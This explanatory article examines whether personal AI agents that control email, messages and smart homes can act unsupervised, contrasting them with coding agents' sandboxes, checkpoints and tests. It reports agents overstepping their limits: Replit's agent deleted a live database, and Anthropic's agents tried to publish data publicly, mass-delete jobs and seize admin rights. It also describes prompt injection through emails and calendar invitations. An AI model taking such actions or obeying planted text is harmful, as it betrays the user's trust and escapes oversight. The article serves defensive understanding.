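# Can AI agents with access to email, messages and home devices be trusted to act unsupervised?

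## How a personal agent turns a request into actions

A personal agent is a language-model system that acts for one person through that person's accounts and devices. The user asks for something in ordinary language, and the agent sends the message, books the table or changes the thermostat. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that an ordinary chatbot, a model without tools, suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". An agent carries out the steps itself, so the user loses a chance to notice the wrong name at the top of a message before it is sent.

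Several companies offered such agents by the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September. It works through a chat thread and, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with a browser that the user can watch. OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot had entered beta testing in August. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users connect to WhatsApp, Slack, email and calendars, rose to prominence in early 2026, when it collected over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, according to Osmani's *Lesson 10*. In the home, Amazon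 has rebuilt its voice assistant as Alexa+, and Google's *Gemini for Home* announced a replacement for the Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Cult of Mac reported in June that Apple's new Siri can act inside other companies' apps through App Intents, which are actions that an app's developer makes available to the system.

### From fixed commands to a model in a loop

Voice assistants could switch on a lamp long before personal agents existed. Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how the early version worked. Developers had to anticipate the exact phrases people would use and keep long lists of them. Users had to remember to say "Alexa, ask", then the name of an add-on, then what they wanted. Software matched each request to one command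 and filled in that command's blanks. A command for setting the temperature, for example, might have one blank for the room and one for the number.

People found this tiresome, but the closed list was useful because the assistant could only carry out commands a developer had written. If a sentence fitted no pattern, the assistant usually responded with an apology. It could still mishear a word and switch on the wrong lamp, but it could not invent a course of action.

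Alexa+ replaces the phrase lists with large language models. These models produce text and cannot operate anything by themselves, so Amazon built a layer that connects them to APIs, the interfaces that let one program operate another. The models can make several API calls in a row. In Amazon's example, a customer asks Alexa+ to make a lunch reservation and let a friend know, and it books the table and then texts the friend. If a company offers no suitable API, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would.

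Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) gives a clear example of how much the model now decides. A customer mentions that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean and that the tag allows only a cold wash. From the washing machine's 30 cycle options, Alexa+ selects a cold-water enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. Of these settings, the customer specified only the cold water. The model inferred the others, probably well, but no developer had paired that sentence with those settings in advance.

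A personal agent works in a loop. The model receives the request and a description of the tools it may use. It then writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send this text to this contact". Other software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's working text. The model reads the result and either writes another call or replies to the user. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* describes Muse and dots in the same way, as the models that power chatbots running in a loop that lets them take steps while the user is doing something else.

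The harness is the ordinary software that runs this loop. It supplies the model's context, runs the tool calls and can refuse them. Every action passes through the harness, so *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats it as a natural place for logging and enforcement.

### One request, step by step

This section uses the example request "Turn the heating down tonight and tell Sam I'll be late tomorrow." The household and its tools are invented, but the format follows common practice.

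When someone speaks a request, a microphone first picks up the sound and a speech recognition model turns it into text. Errors can enter here, before any planning starts. Names like "Sam" and "Pam" are easy to confuse, and people pause halfway through sentences, which led Amazon to rebuild Alexa's speech recognition around large models. Someone who types to Muse or a dot skips this step.

The harness then assembles the text that the language model will read. It contains standing instructions from the maker, the date and time, whatever the agent has stored about the user, the request itself and a list of tools:

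```
set_temperature   Set a thermostat's target temperature.
                  Needs: thermostat, celsius, from, until
find_contact      Search the user's address book.
                  Needs: name
send_message      Send a message from the user's account.
                  Needs: to, channel, send_at, text
read_calendar     List the user's appointments.
                  Needs: date
```

The name "Sam" alone doesn't identify a contact, so the model first calls `find_contact`, which returns two entries: Sam Whitlock, the user's brother, and Sam Adeyemi, a colleague. The stored notes show that the user texts the brother most days, so the model chooses him and writes two more calls. The arrows are added for the reader, and each marks a value that the user never gave.

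```
{ "name": "set_temperature",
  "arguments": {
    "thermostat": "hallway",      <- GUESS: the house has two
    "celsius": 17,                <- GUESS: how far is "down"?
    "from": "22:00",              <- GUESS: when does tonight start?
    "until": "06:30" } }          <- GUESS: no end time given

{ "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "Sam Whitlock",         <- GUESS: there are two Sams
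    "channel": "sms",             <- GUESS: or WhatsApp, or Slack
    "send_at": "now",             <- GUESS: or tomorrow morning
    "text": "Hi Sam, I'll be late
             tomorrow." } }       <- GUESS: late for what? how late?
```

The harness then checks that both tools exist, that the arguments have the right form, and whether the user has permitted these kinds of action. It either sends the user an approval request or passes the calls on. The heating and messaging services run their own checks. These checks catch a word where a number belongs, or an attempt to reach an account that the agent has no access to, but they don't catch the wrong Sam, because a message to the brother is as well formed as one to the colleague.

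Both services report success, and the harness passes their results to the model, which replies, "The heating will drop to 17 degrees at ten, and I've told Sam you'll be late tomorrow." The user hears the temperature and can object to it. But because the reply doesn't give Sam's surname, the user has no reason to suspect that the message didn't go to the colleague they are meeting at nine o'clock.

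The two halves of the request differ in whether they can be undone. A badly chosen temperature means a cold evening at worst, and the user can correct it with one more sentence. Sending the message can't be undone once the brother has read it, so it is an irreversible action, even though this particular one is harmless.

The twelve-word request requires eight guesses, any of which could be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each guess right 95 percent of the time and that the guesses are independent. The chance that all eight are right is then 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 percent. This is not an estimate of how often agents fail, because real guesses are not independent and some errors, such as setting the thermostat a degree off, hardly matter. But it does show how a model that is good at each small choice can still get something wrong in a fair share of errands.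 Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) similarly note in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that each cycle of the loop is another opportunity for flawed reasoning and that errors can compound.

The agent should have asked which Sam the user meant. But if it asked about all eight values, answering its questions would take longer than setting the thermostat by hand.

When Amazon introduced Alexa+, its engineers wrote that language models often give different answers to the same question, which may be acceptable in chat but "not when you're controlling devices in your home". The remedy they described was grounding, which ties the model's answers to reliable sources. Grounding helps with questions about the news but is less useful for deciding what "down" means to a particular household.

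### Connectors, MCP and account access

The agent in the example gets its tools through connectors, each of which links it to one service, such as a mailbox or a home platform. Companies once had to build a separate connector for each pairing of service and assistant. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a service offer tools and data to any compatible agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million a month and calls MCP the industry standard. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its competitors also support MCP, which strengthens the claim. Amazon adopted it for Alexa+ in July 2026, and ChatGPT accepts MCP servers.

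A service runs an MCP server. The agent's software sends it a `tools/list` request and receives a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool expects. To use a tool, the software sends a `tools/call` request. If the call fails, for example because a date has the wrong format, the software passes the error message to the model so that it can correct the mistake and try again.

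The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show users a call's inputs before sending it. But it requires neither, and it prescribes no particular way of involving the user. An agent can therefore comply with MCP while carrying out every call without showing it to the user. The Frontier Model Forum similarly concludes that the security of such controls depends on how carefully each company implements them.

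An agent usually gets access to the user's accounts through OAuth, an open standard that lets a program use an account without being given the password. The agent's app sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user signs in and consents. The service then issues the app a token, a string of characters that the app attaches to later requests. The token is limited to the kinds of access the user has granted, called scopes, and the user or the service can later revoke the token.

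Home Assistant is an open-source platform for running a smart home, and its *Model Context Protocol* describes how an owner connects it to Claude. The owner copies the address of the home's MCP server into Claude's connector settings, presses Connect and logs in to Home Assistant. Claude can then use the home's tools, but it asks for permission before using one unless the owner has chosen to always allow that tool. Choosing "always allow" creates a standing permission, a setting that lets the agent repeat a kind of action without asking again.

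An MCP server can limit the tools it lists to those permitted by the OAuth scopes the user has granted. An agent with no scope for sending mail cannot send any, whatever the model writes. But scopes cover kinds of action, such as sending messages from the user's account. No service offers a scope that covers only the message the user has in mind and the Sam they want to send it to.

### Memory and always-on operation

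The agent in the example used its memory, the information it keeps from one task to the next, to identify which Sam its user texts most. Alexa+ builds its memory from facts that customers ask it to remember and from patterns in what they do. Memory is separate from the working text of the current task. When that text grows too long, the harness may shorten it in a step called context compaction, which can drop earlier instructions.

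Good memory lets an agent rely less on guesses about what a user wants, such as a bedroom at 17 degrees every night. It also preserves mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely, even after its source is gone. If the agent records the brother as the Sam to tell when the user is running late, it will probably write to him next time too.

Many agents no longer wait for a request before they act. ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI agent to dots for longer jobs, can run scheduled tasks once, at set times or when an event occurs, and can also watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Dots go further and look for work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* retells an example from OpenAI in which a dot noticed that an early tester had never sent a publication an invoice.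 The dot prepared the invoice and submitted it after the tester approved it.

That tester was there to approve actions, but the owner of an always-on agent may be asleep or in a meeting, and has to decide in advance which actions can go ahead. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that users can write their own rules for when a dot must ask, though changing passwords and permanently deleting data always require explicit consent. An incoming email or a Slack alert can now also set the agent off, in which case someone other than the user wrote the text that started the work.

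### Three ways to go wrong

Díaz and colleagues call an agent's unintended or harmful acts "rogue actions". It helps to divide this broad category by the source of the error, because a fix for one cause may do nothing for another.

The agent may misread the request. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to "email Mike about the project update" and writes to the wrong Mike, disclosing confidential information. The message to the wrong Sam is the same kind of error. The user asked for a message but didn't specify which Sam, and the agent chose the wrong one. Asking the user which Sam they meant, or showing his full name in the approval request, would have prevented it.

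The model may also do something nobody asked for. For example, after texting Sam, the agent might read tomorrow's calendar and move the nine o'clock meeting to ten, which sends a notice to six colleagues. It interpreted the request correctly but added an action. Asking "Which Sam?" would not prevent this, but denying the agent permission to edit the calendar would. Díaz and colleagues describe an accidental version, in which an agent mistakes the function of a button on a complicated website and buys something. This kind of failure is not always distinct from misreading the request. If the user had said "sort things out, I'll be late tomorrow", they might have wanted the meeting moved.

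Text written by other people can also steer the agent. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, which is text that someone other than its user may have written, such as incoming emails, web pages, calendar invitations and tool results. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in this content so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The Frontier Model Forum also counts "direct" injection, where users type the malicious text, but the danger to a personal agent's owner comes mostly from outsiders. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the agent collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker.

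An instruction planted in a stranger's email can work because the maker's instructions, the user's request and the email all reach the model as text in one prompt. Díaz and colleagues explain that current language models do not rigorously separate these parts. A harness can label the email as outside material, and developers train models to give such material less authority. Both measures lower an attacker's chances, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail. The attacker doesn't need a password, since the agent is already logged in and makes every call with the user's authority. If the agent saves the planted instruction to memory as a fact, it can act on it days later during an unrelated errand, when the email is no longer in the prompt.

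## Why the safeguards of coding agents do not carry over

Programmers were among the first people to leave language-model agents alone with real work. At Nuro, research agents work through the night and have finished changes ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the same kind of loop as Muse or a dot. If a developer writes "fix the failing tests", it runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again to check the edits.

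Much of what makes a coding agent safe to leave alone lies outside the agent. Programmers make mistakes constantly, and they have spent decades building tools to catch and reverse those mistakes before a customer notices. Coding agents work within these safeguards, but most of them are missing when an agent sends email or unlocks a front door. So an agent that can repair a company's software unattended may still need supervision to send a text message.

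### The sandbox

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The first attempt to reach a new internet address needs approval. These limits hold whatever the model writes. Anthropic says a sandbox must restrict both files and the network, because a hijacked agent with an open network could send out the user's login keys, and one with open access to files could break out of the sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly works in a container isolated from the network, according to Wang, Li and Tian's survey of 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

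Programmers can live with that restriction because most of their work is on files already in the folder. An agent that sends messages or buys things cannot do its job without a network connection. Home devices are easier to confine. Software can limit an agent to one thermostat and a range of 16 to 21 degrees, or let it lock a door but never unlock one. The cloud computers that Muse and dots run on keep a bad command off the user's laptop, but they do not protect a person who receives the wrong message.

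Even Claude Code loses some of this protection once someone connects it to a mailbox. Its sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. The MCP servers that would connect Claude Code to a mailbox or home devices run outside the sandbox, and those on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs and suggests putting a container or virtual machine around it. That would protect more of the computer, but it would not stop the agent from sending an email it has permission to send.

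### Undoing a mistake

Claude Code copies a file before editing it, and the user can press Escape twice to return to an earlier state, called a checkpoint. According to Anthropic's page on checkpoints, the program keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, normally deletes them after about 30 days, and does not track files changed by shell commands. For longer-term history, Anthropic recommends version control software such as Git, which records successive states of a project and can restore old ones. With both in place, a developer can tell the agent to try something risky and discard the result.

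*How Claude Code works*, from Anthropic, also says that this protection does not cover actions that affect remote systems, such as databases and APIs, because they "can't be checkpointed". Nearly everything a personal agent does affects a remote system.

The lack of an undo matters more for some actions than for others. A purchase is harder to reverse than a thermostat change but easier to reverse than the text to Sam. Many shops accept returns, which take time and postage, but a seller may refuse to take back a concert ticket. Some messaging apps let a sender withdraw a message, but this helps only if nobody has read it.

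An action should count as reversible only if its effects can be undone, not just the setting it changed. If an agent unlocks the front door at two o'clock and locks it again at ten past, the lock is back as it was, but anyone who came in during those ten minutes may still be in the house. A developer who publishes a password by accident has the same problem, because deleting the file does not help if someone has already seen the password.

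### Knowing whether the job succeeded

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, and calls this "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from". The agent reads whether the check passed or failed and keeps working until it passes. A user can also install a script that stops the agent from finishing before the check passes, although Claude Code lets the agent finish after eight blocked attempts in a row. Without a check, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to find every mistake.

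There is no obvious equivalent of a coding agent's tests for an instruction like "tell Sam I'll be late tomorrow". The messaging service can confirm that it delivered the text, but not that it went to the right Sam. Software can check a little more about a purchase, such as whether the price is below a limit and the parcel is going to the user's address, but it can't check whether the user wanted that pair of shoes.

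Home devices make it surprisingly easy to check that a command was carried out. A thermostat reports its target, a sensor can confirm that the hallway has reached 17 degrees, and many smart locks report whether the bolt is out. But these readings cannot establish that the household meant 17 degrees by "down", or that the person on the doorstep should come in.

Code can also pass every test and still do something nobody wanted. But software tests are worth writing because a programmer can write one once and run it thousands of times, while a test for a single text message would take longer to write than the message.

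### Reviewing the changes

When a coding agent finishes, version control can show a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. On many teams a colleague must also approve the change before it reaches customers, so someone has time to find a mistake before it has any effect. Claude Code can also start a second agent that sees only the diff and the criteria for judging it, so that the reviewer does not simply adopt the reasoning that produced the mistake.

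A personal agent's harness can keep a list of the agent's actions that is as readable as a coding agent's diff, but a sent message appears on that list only after it has gone out. An unsent email or a full shopping basket is closer to a diff, because the user can review it before anything happens. A thermostat change hardly needs this kind of review. A request to unlock a door would benefit from it, but perhaps not when a guest is waiting outside.

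Someone must also be able to check what the agent did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work can take serious effort. Personal errands do not quite fit either description. The user needs no training to see that a text went to the wrong Sam, and is better placed than any expert to notice, but may not check because they delegated the errand to stop thinking about it.

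Programmers who use Claude Code, by contrast, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions. That gives them a lot of practice noticing when it goes wrong, but it does not enable all of them to judge its code. The same study examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

### Other people and unwritten facts

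A programmer can break a private copy of a project without affecting anyone else. Nearly all of the four household actions, however, affect other people. The recipient of a message will take it as the user's own words, a purchase may go on a shared card, and everyone in the house shares the heating and relies on the lock.

A home agent may also take instructions from several people. A coding session usually has one user, whereas a kitchen speaker hears whoever is in the kitchen. "Turn it down" could refer to the music or the heating, depending on who says it and what is on. A visiting child could ask the agent to open the back door. Recognizing each voice would help with both problems, but it would not settle whose preference counts when one person wants the bedroom at 17 degrees and the other wants 20.

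Wang and colleagues argue that even a better model cannot resolve some ambiguities, because the right answer depends on information missing from the prompt. They cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74 percent compared with agents that could not ask.

A coding agent can find much of the missing information by searching the project's files, running the program, and reading a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A household rarely writes down that the baby sleeps in the study this week, or that "the back door" means the one at the side. An agent may eventually collect such facts in its memory, but it usually learns them after getting something wrong, and they go out of date.

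The difference also affects how often an agent should interrupt the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, nudges Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. That is reasonable when a wrong assumption can be fixed by rewinding, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that has to decide which of two people named Sam the user means.

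### Where the contrast breaks down

Coding agents cause irreversible damage too. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that runs an online programming service, deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to an overly broad sandbox, which gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

Anthropic describes three near misses involving agents used by its own staff. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which the company runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A third, which had been asked for read-only access to billing, tried to take on a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier,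 the second model that reviews actions, stopped all three.

The company also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These rates do not describe ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use. They also depend on a model's grading of the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the sessions show that coding agents sometimes damage live systems even when a person is approving their actions.

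By default, auto mode blocks many of the actions that a coding agent's other safeguards don't cover, including deployments to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, destruction of files that existed before the session, and transfers of sensitive data to outside addresses. The classifier trusts the project's folder and the remote copies set up when the session began, and treats everything else as external until someone configures it otherwise. Almost everything a personal agent deals with, including the user's brother, would count as external.

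Anthropic has nonetheless begun to extend the mechanism beyond code. On 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. The company said in the announcement that the safety data applied specifically to Claude Code. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

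The contrast also fails in the other direction, since many of a personal agent's mistakes are easier to fix than a bad edit to a large program. If a lamp comes on in the wrong room, the user can correct it with one more instruction, and an agent that only drafts emails can do little harm. Facts that nobody has written down still matter a little, because switching off a plug labelled "lamp 2" can do damage if someone has plugged a freezer into it.

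It is therefore more useful to ask what an action can affect than whether the agent is a "coding" or a "personal" one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes the related point that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Coding agents do much of their work in environments where mistakes stay contained and only occasionally act outside them, whereas a personal agent that sends messages and buys things does so on almost every errand.

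### What agents do now

Anthropic's study of autonomy measured some aspects of how people use agents. It used Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its public API. The company could examine each of those calls only in isolation. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

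The median stretch of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

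Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, though it acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, it is good news for coding, but this kind of oversight does not help much with an agent that works while its owner is asleep.

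In the API sample, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and many personal agents are meant to send email.

The 0.8 percent is not a reliable forecast for them, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and no other field for more than a few percentage points. The sample also counted calls rather than tasks, so a coding session with hundreds of file edits had hundreds of chances to appear in it. The request to turn down the heating and text Sam took only three calls, and one of them was irreversible.

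Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper bounds. Claude could not distinguish real actions from tests or determine whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. The data come from one company and end in early 2026, before Muse and dots appeared. One group of calls in the sample, which automatically sent reminders to meeting participants, does resemble a personal agent's work. It scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk on Anthropic's ten-point scales, which is probably fair as long as the list of participants is correct.

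### Twenty actions a day

None of these figures measures how often an agent gets an action right. The best-known measure of what agents can do doesn't help much either. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Newer models have surpassed it, but the success rate matters more here than the length of the task. A programmer with good tests can discard the failed attempts and keep the others, but an agent that sends half its text messages to the wrong people isn't useful.

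A better test for errands would run each task several times and count it as passed only if every try succeeded. Suppose one agent has a one in ten chance of failing any task, while another always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest. Both succeed 90 percent of the time on average. But over ten independent tries at each task, the first agent would pass only about 35 percent of the tasks (0.9 to the tenth power), while the second would pass 90 percent. The second agent is much easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

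The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2026 that the field still needs standardized benchmarks for reliability on sensitive tasks, even when nobody is attacking the agent. Developers do repeat tests for narrower purposes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, repeatedly gave the same case to the classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague.

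In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, so the uncertainty about new attacks is larger. The test also measured resistance to attackers, so it is little evidence of whether an agent will avoid its own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong Sam.

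Without a measured error rate, we can still calculate what a given rate would mean. Suppose an agent performs 20 actions a day, each independent and equally likely to be right. At 99 percent reliability, it has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of completing a day without errors, so about 18 percent of days contain at least one. The table extends this to a year of 7,300 actions. Its last column assumes that five of the 20 daily actions are messages or purchases that nobody can undo.

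| Reliability per action | Days with an error | Errors a year | Irreversible errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 73 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 7 | 2 |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Real errors cluster, for instance when an agent has stored the wrong Sam in its memory. Clustering means that fewer days contain an error, but the expected total for the year is still 73.

The last column depends heavily on how often the agent's work involves irreversible actions. If only 0.8 percent of its actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, it would take about 58 of them a year, and at 99 percent reliability it would get one wrong roughly every 20 months. An equally reliable agent that takes five irreversible actions a day would get one wrong about every three weeks.

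This is also why average reliability can improve without reducing irreversible errors. Suppose the other 15 daily actions are commands to lamps and thermostats, and an update raises their reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent but doesn't change the reliability of messages and purchases. Total errors fall from 73 a year to about 24 and average reliability rises to roughly 99.7 percent, but the agent still makes the same 18 irreversible errors.

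## Google Home and Home Assistant: which controls an agent gets

The quickest way to ensure that an agent never unlocks a door for the wrong person, however error-prone it is, is to give it no way to unlock doors. The platform that runs a home's devices is well placed to impose such limits. Google Home and Home Assistant both let outside agents connect through MCP. Google does not let these agents unlock doors in any customer's home. Home Assistant lets the owner decide which controls agents get, and its default settings withhold almost nothing.

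### What Google opens and what it blocks

*Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google opened its Home MCP server to early users on 16 September 2026. Any agent that supports MCP can connect, including Claude and OpenClaw. According to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*, a connected agent can list the home's rooms and devices, read each device's current state and operate the compatible ones. The agent can also look up past states and a log of events, so an owner could ask what happened while they were out.

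Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* quotes Google as saying that agents can work with "all of the devices and event history" in a home. Early testers used this access to summarize footage from several cameras at once, Constantin reports. A parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. An agent can also count the household's loads of laundry in a week, build a control screen to replace Google's, and announce through a speaker that it has finished a long job.

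Few households have this yet. Early access is limited to American subscribers to Google's $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan, and only in English. The owner has to create a project in Google Cloud, switch on the Home API, configure an OAuth consent screen, obtain a client ID and secret, and publish the result as an app. Google suggests having the agent do this configuration. The agent may therefore fill in the consent screen on which its owner approves it, so owners have good reason to read that screen before signing in.

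Agents cannot unlock doors through Home MCP, as both Constantin and Digital Trends report. This is inconvenient for an owner at work who wants Claude to let in the neighbor who feeds the cat. But a mistake with a lock can let a stranger into the house, and most owners can open the door themselves from the lock's own app.

Google also warns in its developer documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Google runs the server that receives the tool calls, but another company usually makes the harness that sends them and controls whether the user must approve them first. A Google home is therefore safer with an agent that requests approval than with one whose owner has turned approvals off, and Google can't tell its customers whether an agent will request approval.

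Two other permissions are worth checking before an owner connects an agent. One is access to the names that some cameras attach to the faces they recognize, which turn an event log into a record of who was home and when. The other is the ability to create automations, which are stored rules, such as "turn on the porch light at sunset", that run without a model. If an agent misunderstands a request and saves its mistake as an automation, the mistake will recur every time the rule runs.

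Google lets ordinary third-party apps create, schedule and delete automations for the devices they can access, according to its *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*. These rules cover apps in general, so they don't establish what a Home MCP agent may do, but they show how finely a platform can divide access. The owner can allow or refuse each type of device and, for types Google considers sensitive, such as locks, can choose individual devices.

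Even with these controls, an owner who grants an app access to every device of one type also gives it access to any device of that type the household adds later. An owner who approves access to cameras when the only one is on the porch may also be approving access to one installed in the nursery next year. If one person removes an app from their own Google account page, other household members who connected it keep their access until someone removes it in the Google Home app.

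### What the owner chooses in Home Assistant

Home Assistant groups the tools it offers to agents into sets. With the Device control set, an agent can read and operate only the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. An entity is one sensor or function, and a device may have several. For example, an owner could let an agent read a smart lock's battery level without letting it operate the lock.

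Another set, also called Home Assistant, manages the platform itself and works only for administrators. It lets an agent read every entity, log and history, reload the integrations that connect particular devices and services, and perform any action. Integrations can add their own sets, and the one for KNX, a standard for connecting building controls, does.

The default settings give an agent all of this. Home Assistant's main MCP address exposes every set of tools, including those that integrations add later, and requires an administrator account. An owner who follows the standard steps therefore signs in as an administrator and gives the agent the administrator tools. Hiding the front door from voice assistants then doesn't protect it, because those tools can reach every entity, including those the owner hasn't exposed.

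The account requirement prevents a teenager with an ordinary account from connecting an agent to the administrator tools, but it does not limit an agent that an administrator has already connected.

Approval requests add some protection, but the administrator set includes a general tool named Call action. If the owner gives that tool standing permission when asking the agent to control a lamp, the permission also covers the lock.

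An owner can do much better by turning off the option that exposes all sets and choosing Device control alone. A read-only option, off by default, removes every tool that changes anything. Both options apply only to the main address. Each set also has its own address, which ignores the options and is never read-only. If an owner turns on read-only but copies the Device control address by mistake, the agent can still operate every device the owner has exposed.

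Home Assistant owners can catch some of these mistakes by checking what the agent sees. When an address includes Device control, the owner can request a plain-text snapshot of the exposed entities. The snapshot doesn't cover everything an administrator tool can reach, so it is a better check on a narrow configuration than on the default one.

| | Google Home MCP | Home Assistant by default | Home Assistant with Device control only |
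|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | All in the home | All | Those the owner exposes |
| Past events | Yes | Yes | Current states only |
| Unlocking doors | Blocked | Possible | Depends on whether the owner exposes the lock |
| Who sets the limit | Google | Nobody, until the owner changes a setting | The owner |

Engadget notes that experts have criticized MCP for not enforcing authentication, the check on who is connecting. Google Home and Home Assistant both use an OAuth sign-in, which should keep a stranger's agent out. Sign-in doesn't help when the owner's agent reads a stranger's text and acts on it. Gemini did this when researchers used a calendar invitation to operate devices in a house.

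### Why a missing tool is stronger than an instruction

Writing "never unlock the front door" in the agent's standing instructions is less secure than withholding the unlock tool. The model would usually follow the instruction, but it might unlock the door if an attacker's text claimed that an emergency had changed the rule, or if context compaction had dropped the instruction.

If the platform provides no way to unlock doors, an agent can't unlock one, whatever reasoning the model produces. Leaving the tool off the list isn't quite enough, because the model could still call a guessed name like `unlock_door`, so the server must also reject that call. If one general tool operates every device, the server must check the arguments too, accepting "lock" and rejecting "unlock".

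*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) provides some evidence of how much an instruction achieves. Sun, Liu and Weng built 16 simulated environments, each with a few tools, and wrote 400 requests that an agent should refuse. One environment is a smart home with tools that can show camera footage and unlock doors. Its harmful requests include using leftover access to harass a former partner, manipulating a tenant's devices to force a rent payment, and disabling carbon monoxide detectors.

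Sun and colleagues gave these requests to seven openly available models, either at the start of a session or after the agent had completed up to 20 ordinary tasks. In a separate comparison, they added an instruction to put the user's safety first and refuse harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each agent had acted harmfully or intended to. The researchers don't report separate results for the smart home, which accounts for 25 of the 400 requests, so the averages below cover all seven models and all 16 environments.

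| Share of harmful requests handled safely | First request in a session | After 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 47% | 72% |
| With the safety instruction | 66% | 87% |

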